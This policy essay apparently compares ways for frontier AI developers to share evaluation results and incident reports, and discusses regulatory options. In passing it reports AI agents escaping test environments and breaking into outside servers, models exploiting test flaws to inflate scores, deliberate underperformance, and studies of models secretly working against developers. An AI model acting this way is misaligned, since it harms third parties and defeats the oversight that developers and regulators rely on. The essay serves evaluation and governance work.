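Some effects of the delay may be permanent. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that a system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply unless its maker changes it significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply from 2030. Under the original dates, a company that launches a hiring tool in January 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Now it can keep selling the same tool to private employers indefinitely without complying. This exemption was already in the Act, but the delay gave makers of such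 tools 16 more months to qualify for it. Many products will probably lose the exemption sooner than critics fear because AI products change often, but a company might put off improving a tool to keep the exemption.

Starting on time would also have caused a problem, because companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. The Commission had wanted the rules to start whenever the standards and guidance were ready, or on the later dates if they weren't ready by then. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, Out-Law reports, hoping to make the law more predictable. A fixed date would suit a developers' pool too. If the pool could open only once everyone had agreed on the procedures, a developer that didn't want to share could keep it closed by prolonging the talks.

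The EU took a different approach to general-purpose models, which include the most advanced ones. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. Their developers can follow the code of practice instead, and their obligations began on schedule in August 2025. The code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but they had workable rules while the makers of hiring software were still waiting. A code for a small group of similar companies is easier to write, so the comparison only partly supports starting without full agreement.

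### Pooling first

One large public database pools test results without first requiring agreement on test procedures. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database, which anyone can contribute to, and a common format for the results. By May 2026 it held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which contributors had collected from papers, leaderboards and test logs in 31 different formats.

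Comparing results revealed faults that a drafting committee would probably not have foreseen. The researchers reran some published tests and converted the old and new results into the common format. In one test, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe, because a data-processing program had changed the order of the rows. In another, a model's official score was zero because its recorded answers were empty. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it answered and got a few questions right.

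However, a later agreement on definitions cannot recover settings that nobody reported if the original logs are gone. In 98% of the rows, the company or service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. About 71% of the results come from a single source that collects research papers, and papers often leave out such details.

Pooling before agreeing procedures is therefore safer for full written accounts of incidents than for bare test scores. Analysts can reclassify a written account years later, as NASA's analysts do with pilots' reports, but they can't reinterpret a bare score in the same way.

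### A narrow start

The Frontier Model Forum's members began with a narrow exchange in March 2025, without first making their tests or definitions alike. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining what the companies could share and arranging legal protection. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

| Category | Examples |
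|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | People who may try to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous action by models |

Only member companies take part. If the agreement did not also limit how they may use the information, a company could use news of a rival's new capability to plan its own products, and competition authorities might well object.

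Most of this information is useful without a common test. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own models the same day. Warnings about capabilities are harder to use, because their seriousness depends on the tools, budget and number of attempts used in the testing.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve legitimate work or an attack. This is some evidence that a narrow pool can lead to common procedures.

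The update contains no figures. It omits how many flaws members shared and fixed, how long this took and whether every member contributed. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but a yearly count of flaws shared and fixed would help an attacker little. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell whether members use the exchange often or only a few times a year.

The narrow scope also has a drawback. The categories concern flaws in models and threats to them, so they may not cover a gap in a test environment like the one through which OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still lists the same three categories. The Forum plans to make its exchange work with incident-reporting schemes and to invite other developers of advanced models to take part.

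### What OpenAI wants outside evaluators to disclose

Developers could also make their records common without making their methods common. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) proposes this for outside tests of advanced models. It asks evaluators to disclose six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

| Item | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
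| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, looks for the limit of a capability, or tries out safeguards |
| Content | Enough about the tasks to show which skills or failures they test |
| Tested system | The model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Elicitation | How the evaluator drew out the result, and how well this fits the claim |
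| Validity checks | How the evaluator looked for cheating, leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how any cases affected the score |

Developers should agree first on the claim an evaluation is meant to support, because it determines which set-up is appropriate. Epoch AI and OpenAI would both use one scaffold to compare models and another to find out how much a single model can do. Comparing models also requires a fixed budget, while finding a model's limit requires the largest budget that a capable user might reasonably have. To test safeguards, evaluators should attack as strongly as the expected adversary could.

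The budget matters because a model might score higher with a larger one. In a British government test of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and models were still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound and reporting the expected cost per success where possible. For example, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $200 each costs an attacker about $4,000 per success, while one that succeeds in 40% of attempts at $2,000 each costs about $5,000. The first model is therefore cheaper for an attacker who can keep trying, despite its much lower success rate.

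The validity checks can change a result just as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After its staff read the records and stopped counting successes achieved by exploiting flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours. A database could therefore contain both 13 hours and 6 hours for the same model and test, and readers would need a note on the checks to understand why.

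OpenAI is writing about how others should examine its models, so its choices deserve some suspicion. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its programming agent, which is reasonable because many customers use the models that way. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models, which could favour OpenAI if its models had more practice with Codex than the others did. Even a company's own scaffold may not suit all of its models. In one benchmark that Batzner and colleagues analysed, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude model and lowered that of another.

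The playbook does not settle how to test whether a model tends to misbehave, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested causes more trouble for these tests than for any others. OpenAI hopes these disclosures will contribute to formal standards. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* links them to its work with the Appia Foundation, a new standards organisation.

### Every Eval Ever, field by field

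OpenAI's list is advice for people writing reports. Every Eval Ever turns similar information into fields that a computer can check, grouped in five blocks:

| Block | What it records | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether they developed the model, and whether it comes from a test run or a publication | Yes |
| Model | Name and developer, and the hosting company or software that ran it | The model's identity only |
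| Configuration | Temperature, length limits, tools and other settings | No |
| Results | The test, the source of its data, the score, how to read it, and its uncertainty | Yes, except the uncertainty |
| Individual answers | Prompts, outputs, scores and tool calls for each question | No |

Each record must also name the evaluation software and give the date the record was created. The date of the test is optional.

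The format includes instructions for reading a score, with fields for the scale and for whether a lower score is better. These are useful because a score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model produces abusive text, but poor if it measures how often its code works.

If two results conflict, the database keeps both. LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that Hugging Face researchers needed a lengthy investigation to find that the testers had used different evaluation software. With the software recorded next to each score, a reader could find this explanation much faster. Contributors can correct an error but cannot quietly overwrite the old record.

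Contributors may leave a field blank if they don't know the answer, and no default value takes its place. But the optional fields include most of the settings that determine whether two scores are comparable. On average across the 31 formats, records include the temperature only 23% of the time and the sample size behind the uncertainty estimate 30% of the time.

This leniency makes sense for a database of old results, because strict rules would exclude most of them. IBM Research puts the cost of rerunning those tests at up to $370,000, even without the expensive agent tests. A pool for new safety tests can be stricter. Developers know their own settings when they run a test, so the pool could require the configuration fields and reject incomplete records. It would also need more fields for teams of agents, which the format only partly supports.

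### Which parts need to match

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, separate laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and certification. A law might require an AI system to be fair, a standard might define fairness, and an assessment procedure would set out how to test for it. Companies can agree on one layer and still differ on the next, as the EU's quality-management standard shows. The parts of an evaluation or incident procedure can likewise have different degrees of agreement:

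| Part | Suggested treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Identical for a short list of terms | A field is useless if people understand its name differently |
| Test tasks | Identical for a small core, otherwise free | The core permits comparison, and other tests can find other dangers |
| Test set-up | Identical for comparisons, otherwise a common format | Differences in set-up can be larger than differences between models |
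| Elicitation | Free, with the effort recorded in a common format | The best method depends on the model |
| Thresholds | Free, and published beside the score | They reflect judgements about acceptable risk as well as measurements |
| Incident fields | Common format | Analysts can then select the events they need |
| Deadlines | Free, with all dates recorded | A company can meet several deadlines by keeping to the shortest |
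| Severity scales | Free, with the underlying facts recorded | Facts can be put on any scale later |

Vocabulary is the easiest part to agree on, and it should come early because the two recording schemes use the same word for different things. OpenAI's glossary uses "harness" for the prompts, tools and control software around a model, which is roughly a scaffold, while Every Eval Ever uses it for the software that runs a benchmark and calculates the score. If a form had a "harness" field, one developer could correctly enter the name of its agent software and another the name of its scoring program.

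The term "perplexity" causes a similar problem. Batzner and colleagues show that the model Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 if testers average its prediction loss over tokens and 8.79 if they average it over words. A reader could convert one figure into the other using the number of tokens per word, about 1.28 here, but only if the record states which average the testers used.

A small set of common test tasks would show how much results differ between laboratories, which no form can do. Developers could spend the rest of their testing time as they liked.

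Test set-ups keep changing even within one company. Anthropic averaged its results on a popular software benchmark over five runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. Requiring the same number of runs for every test would be wasteful, since a cheap test can be repeated many more times than an expensive one. When a common set-up changes, a good model is METR, which moved its tests to new software, announced the change and retested models under the new conditions.

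Regulators can fairly object to letting each developer choose its own thresholds. If a law requires a company to act when its model becomes dangerous, two companies with the same evidence should have the same duty. The law can ensure this by setting its own threshold, and developers can still keep stricter ones. Until such a law exists, the pool can record scores and verdicts in separate fields.

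A single severity level combines several kinds of harm, so one developer may give its highest level to any injury and another to losses above $10 million. If each record contains the number of people hurt, the money lost and the number of organisations affected, a reader can apply either scale. The FIRE format for banks suggests that the contents of incident reports can be agreed while deadlines and reporting triggers still differ.

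The EU's AI Act originally required the Commission to write a compulsory template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The 2026 regulation replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that companies can adapt their plans to their own organisation. This will probably make the plans harder for authorities to compare.

### Two developers fill in the same forms

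The following evaluation record is invented. Both developers used the same 40 simulated network attacks, but with different methods.

| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The most the model can do | Comparison with B's previous model |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| Scaffold | Built for this test | Standard, open source |
| Budget per attempt | 100 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
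| Attempts | Five, and one success is enough | One |
| Tasks solved | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Check for cheating | Staff read every success and rejected two before counting | None |
| Log of each attempt | Attached | Attached |

The logs allow a fairer comparison than the scores alone, 60% and 45%, which would probably lead readers to conclude that A's model is the better hacker. Suppose the logs show that A's model solved 16 tasks on its first attempt, 12 of them with fewer than 10 million tokens. Under B's limits, A's model would then have solved about 12 tasks, fewer than the 18 that B's model solved.

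This correction is rough, and the reader still can't say which model is more dangerous. A's model might have worked faster if it had known its budget was small, and we can't tell from the logs how it would have done with B's scaffold. Some of B's successes may be cheating, and a gap of six tasks out of 40 could also be chance.

A regulator can still conclude from the record that A's model can complete at least 24 of these attacks with generous resources. B's figure could be too high, because nobody checked for cheating, or too low, because the budget was small. The regulator could therefore ask B to read the 18 successes to check for cheating, and to run the test again with 100 million tokens and five attempts.

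The incident record, also invented, covers two events in the same month.

| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent under test entered a university's server with a leaked password | An agent under test found an open internet connection, and staff closed it before the agent used it |
| Began | 3 March | 9 March |
| Discovered | 21 March | 9 March |
| Reported | 24 March | 10 March |
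| Who noticed | The university | An automated monitor |
| Outside organisations entered | One | None |
| Known harm | None | None |
| Cause | Open internet connection (known) | Faulty network setting (estimated) |
| Severity on own scale | 2 out of 5 | Moderate |
| Events the developer records | Unauthorised entry and harm | The same, plus near misses |

A third developer could use both records by checking its own test environment for open connections. It would not need to know whether "2 out of 5" is worse than "moderate", which it could not tell from the records.

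The last field prevents a more serious mistake. Suppose A's register has three records for the year and B's has 14, of which 12 are near misses, which A does not collect. The totals make B look much worse, but if readers count only the events in which an agent entered an outside organisation, A has three and B has two. A's count may still be too low, because A learned of the March entry from the university 18 days later and may have missed others. To compare rates of failure, readers would also need to know how much work each company's agents did and how thoroughly each company searched its logs.

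### Tidy but incomparable data

A common form can make poor data look more orderly than it is. Database users can easily sort a column of scores, but few will read the fields that explain why the scores should not be ranked. The American patient safety database received correctly formatted reports that were of little use to analysts. Developers might also lose interest in the harder work of agreeing on a test if they could satisfy a regulator by filling in a form.

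Much of this objection is right. No form can turn B's single attempt with 10 million tokens into five attempts with 100 million. But without the form, people will still compare 60% with 45%, and they will have no way to discover that the tests differed. The attached logs made it possible to correct for the number of attempts and, roughly, for the token budget. Records can also show which differences are worth removing. If results vary much more with the scaffold than with the temperature, developers can negotiate a common scaffold and let temperatures differ.

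The pool's design could reduce the danger of false comparisons. When the claims, budgets or attempts differ, its software could show scores in separate lists instead of ranking them together. It could also mark results from the common core tasks as the only ones suitable for direct comparison. These restrictions would annoy some users, but a ranking that combined A's and B's scores would be worse than no ranking at all.

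Outside organisations could remove more of the differences by testing every developer's model themselves. Under one proposal, a developer would give an outside tester access to a nearly finished model at least a week before release. The tester would apply an agreed method and publish the results at launch. A developer that thought the standard scaffold disadvantaged its model could ask for a second run with its own tools, and the tester would publish both scores. Part of the method could come from the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for third-party evaluators.

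Developers could also give the runner their own internal tests to use on every company's models, with the questions kept secret. This would preserve the variety of separate test programmes while removing the differences between the laboratories that run them. Developers would probably want assurance that the runner would not pass their questions to competitors, and each competitor would need to trust that the test did not favour the company that wrote it.

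The arrangement would demand more of developers than they accept now. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer. A week is also short for agent tests that need several long attempts. The runner would have to check that the model it tested was essentially the one the company released, which is difficult from outside. Incident records would still depend on what each developer noticed and wrote down, because a runner cannot repeat an incident the way it can repeat a test.

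## Who should write and run the common procedures?

Somebody has to write a common procedure, revise it as models change, and deal with developers that ignore it. Developers could set up their own organisation, make promises to a government but do the work themselves, or leave the work to a regulator. People are pursuing all three options in the United States.

### A standards body run by the developers

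Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates US brokers. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

The AI body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether its weights were public or private. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get round safeguards. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

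Hassabis expects developers to help with the early tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret. It might update them every quarter, far faster than the committees writing Europe's standards. Testers would then have to run the old and new versions side by side to keep scores comparable. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with developers for researchers.

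The White House soon took an interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days later Bloomberg reported an official review of a proposal based on FINRA. The administration drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

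The three companies are therefore planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working on a standards body, but not that they have launched one (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). Hassabis had hoped to have it running before the end of 2026 (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By September the target was the end of the year or early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

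The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should keep their existing promises, and accredit auditors. In September the working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

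The plan omits what makes brokers obey FINRA. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve its rules. No law would require a developer to join the Standards Authority, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers are still undefined. A member that disliked a rule could leave. Customers and insurers might eventually insist on membership, which would make leaving expensive, but the Authority could not count on this in its first years.

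### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. The Standard reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for these layers on 3 December.

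| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
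| Committee of the board | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates are awkward because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. It is also unclear whether all six companies will use the same standards. If each writes its own, auditors could find that all six had met their standards, and nobody would know which company had the strongest controls.

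The accord commits the signatories to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, so it could lead to common procedures. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, points out that the original 308 words contained no deadlines, named no auditors and set no penalties. The December dates address only the missing deadlines. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord and welcomes it, argues that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)).

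OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of past interventions.
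- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs after training.
- Goodfire will work at OpenAI and analyse models while they are still in training.

These evaluators will see far more than an outsider testing a public model could. Depending on the work, they may get source code and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible. Their variety is also useful, since Transluce could find a fault in a test OpenAI relies on, and Goodfire might spot a problem before that test is run.

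But their reports won't show whether OpenAI is safer than Google. Even if Google hired the same four, they might examine different models and ask different questions. Developers could make the reports easier to compare by having every company's auditors answer a few common questions, such as how often the company's monitors catch a model that is deliberately breaking a rule. Auditors could still choose their own methods for answering them.

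OpenAI also chose its own evaluators, and some are closer to the company than others. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consultancy more than an audit. The accord gives none of the evaluators the power to stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to support them (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

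### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would supply such tools. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
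| Against what standard | No binding federal standard | The conditions for a federal licence | Safety standards set by the government |
| Government's power | Block dangerous models | Refuse approval, without which a model cannot be released | Block release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER bill would require outside checks but not common procedures. Under the version introduced in July, licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's own framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds for cyberattacks differently, and both could pass. Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomes a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could produce better methods, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose their own.

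The July version would also have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. A developer could then face a federal minimum and stricter rules in several states, so the country might still lack a single procedure.

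Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill attaches the most direct consequence to a test, because a developer must win approval before releasing a model. The regulator would rely on the work of private verifiers, so their quality would matter a great deal. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as making the Trump administration's present approach official.

SAFE AI goes furthest towards a common procedure. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. Testing before internal use would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The bill, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to other people. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects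 that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems.

In July Anthropic's Amodei favoured a federal agency like the one for aviation, with power to block a release from its first day (Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026)). Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

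An evaluation can show that a model is able to carry out a serious cyberattack, but it could rarely prove that an attack is imminent, because that depends on who gets hold of the model and what they intend. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic calls the draft sensible and says it reflects proposals the company has made since June. At the end of November, Amodei published a broader outline that includes compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and power to block models that fail (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

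### Expertise, independence and speed

The table compares the options on the assumption that Congress passes something like one of the three bills.

| | Developers' own body | White House accord | Federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High | High, where evaluators get inside access | Depends on whom it can hire |
| Independence from developers | Low | Mixed | High if it does its own testing |
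| Speed | Months | Already under way | Emergency powers soon, most other rules much later |
| Open-weight and foreign developers | Few at first | Meta and Nvidia, but no foreign company | Those above the bill's thresholds that operate in the United States |
| Enforcement | Undefined | Reputation | Blocking orders and, under some bills, fines |

Lawmakers can easily miss technical details. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two representatives introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report certain incidents. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Engineers who run such tests would probably have noticed this gap.

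People with the right expertise and no ties to the industry are also hard to find. 李 names two possible science advisers to the Standards Authority, though some of the people on the working group's lists had not yet been approached. Beth Barnes founded METR, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both would know the subject well, but Barnes could be advising on METR's accreditation, and Christiano on rules for a company that his foundation oversees. The Authority would need strict rules about when an adviser has to stand aside.

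Payment causes a similar problem. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This prevents developers from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator who reports bad news may still lose next year's contract. A regulator could assign evaluators to companies and collect the fees itself, so that no evaluator depended for work on the company it was judging.

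Government testing would avoid this conflict and may be practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private assessment industry. If each of the five released six frontier models a year and each review took 30 days, testers would have two or three reviews in progress at a time on average (5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5). That seems manageable for a well-funded agency, though testing every model before internal use would add a lot of work. The institute also warns that a duty to test would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

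The government's main weakness is that it is slow. SAFE AI would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028.

Common procedures may not become law while Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats from January. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reporting might win that much support. Congress could therefore require common incident procedures well before it agreed on any safety test.

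Some campaigners would still rather wait for a law than trust companies to write the rules. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations ask the government to set mandatory standards and require independent audits. But companies would keep using different private procedures until a law passed. A regulator could later adopt the useful parts of a voluntary scheme if those who wrote it had published the methods and the evidence behind them.

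### Who would escape the rules

A voluntary body cannot bind developers that don't join, but a law can also leave some developers out. According to PolicyRisk, the July version of FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company counted as a large developer if, in the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Only very large developers would need outside verification, and the thresholds for that group were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

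These limits spare small companies, which the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents as a strength of the bill. But a company that built a dangerous model for $800 million would not count as a large developer. Hassabis's proposal would include it, because his benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than what it cost. A spending limit is easier to check before training begins, because a benchmark requires a model to test. A law could use both and apply whichever limit a developer reached first.

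Open-weight models are harder to control under any of these arrangements. Once such a model is public, a regulator can stop American companies from hosting it but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight developers, but the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations will probably leave many of them out. Foreign developers that wanted to sell in the United States would have a reason to cooperate, though a company that simply published its weights abroad would have much less reason to.

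Technical bodies could help procedures work across borders. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, plans to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check. OpenAI hopes this will help institutions in different countries trust each other's work. The company also takes part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. The foundation and the committee could supply definitions and record formats to a regulator or whoever else was in charge, but they couldn't make a developer use them.

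### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects in a blog post quoted by CNA that no one has settled who will write the rules, who will have a say in them and who will benefit.

Large developers could gain from expensive rules even if they sincerely believed in them. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer earning $10 billion, but 20% from one earning $100 million. Large developers also already have most of the teams and committees that the accord describes, while a smaller competitor would have to create them. According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, has described the developers' safety campaign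 as a way to lock out competitors.

Hassabis's proposal would address some of this by exempting start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, representing open-source developers on the board, and letting any organisation join the frontier group by building a good enough model. Sam Altman of OpenAI defends coordination on the grounds that it gives companies enough time to work safely, and that people become frightened when they suspect some developers won't do the right thing.

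The exemption would protect a small company only until it caught up with its larger rivals. It would then have to follow rules that those rivals had written, perhaps around their own products. Giving smaller developers a share of the votes would answer Gomez better than an exemption. The cost is easier to deal with, because a common body could charge both developers in the example the same share of revenue. About 0.4% would pay for both audits, and the smaller company would owe about $400,000 instead of $20 million.

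Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Amodei had already acknowledged that a joint effort to slow development could in effect breach antitrust law and that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord's provision for regular meetings might serve as that waiver.

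*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is more cautious and warns that the meetings themselves may raise antitrust concerns. This seems the safer reading, because a voluntary accord does not change the law, and the administration's approval would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

The risk depends on what the companies agree. If they all record the same facts about a test or an incident, each can still release any model whenever it likes. A common threshold that delayed every company's next model would be much closer to what the lawsuit alleges. Hassabis's proposal covers both, since the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Under SAFE AI, the government would order the same slowdown, and the companies would not need to agree anything among themselves.
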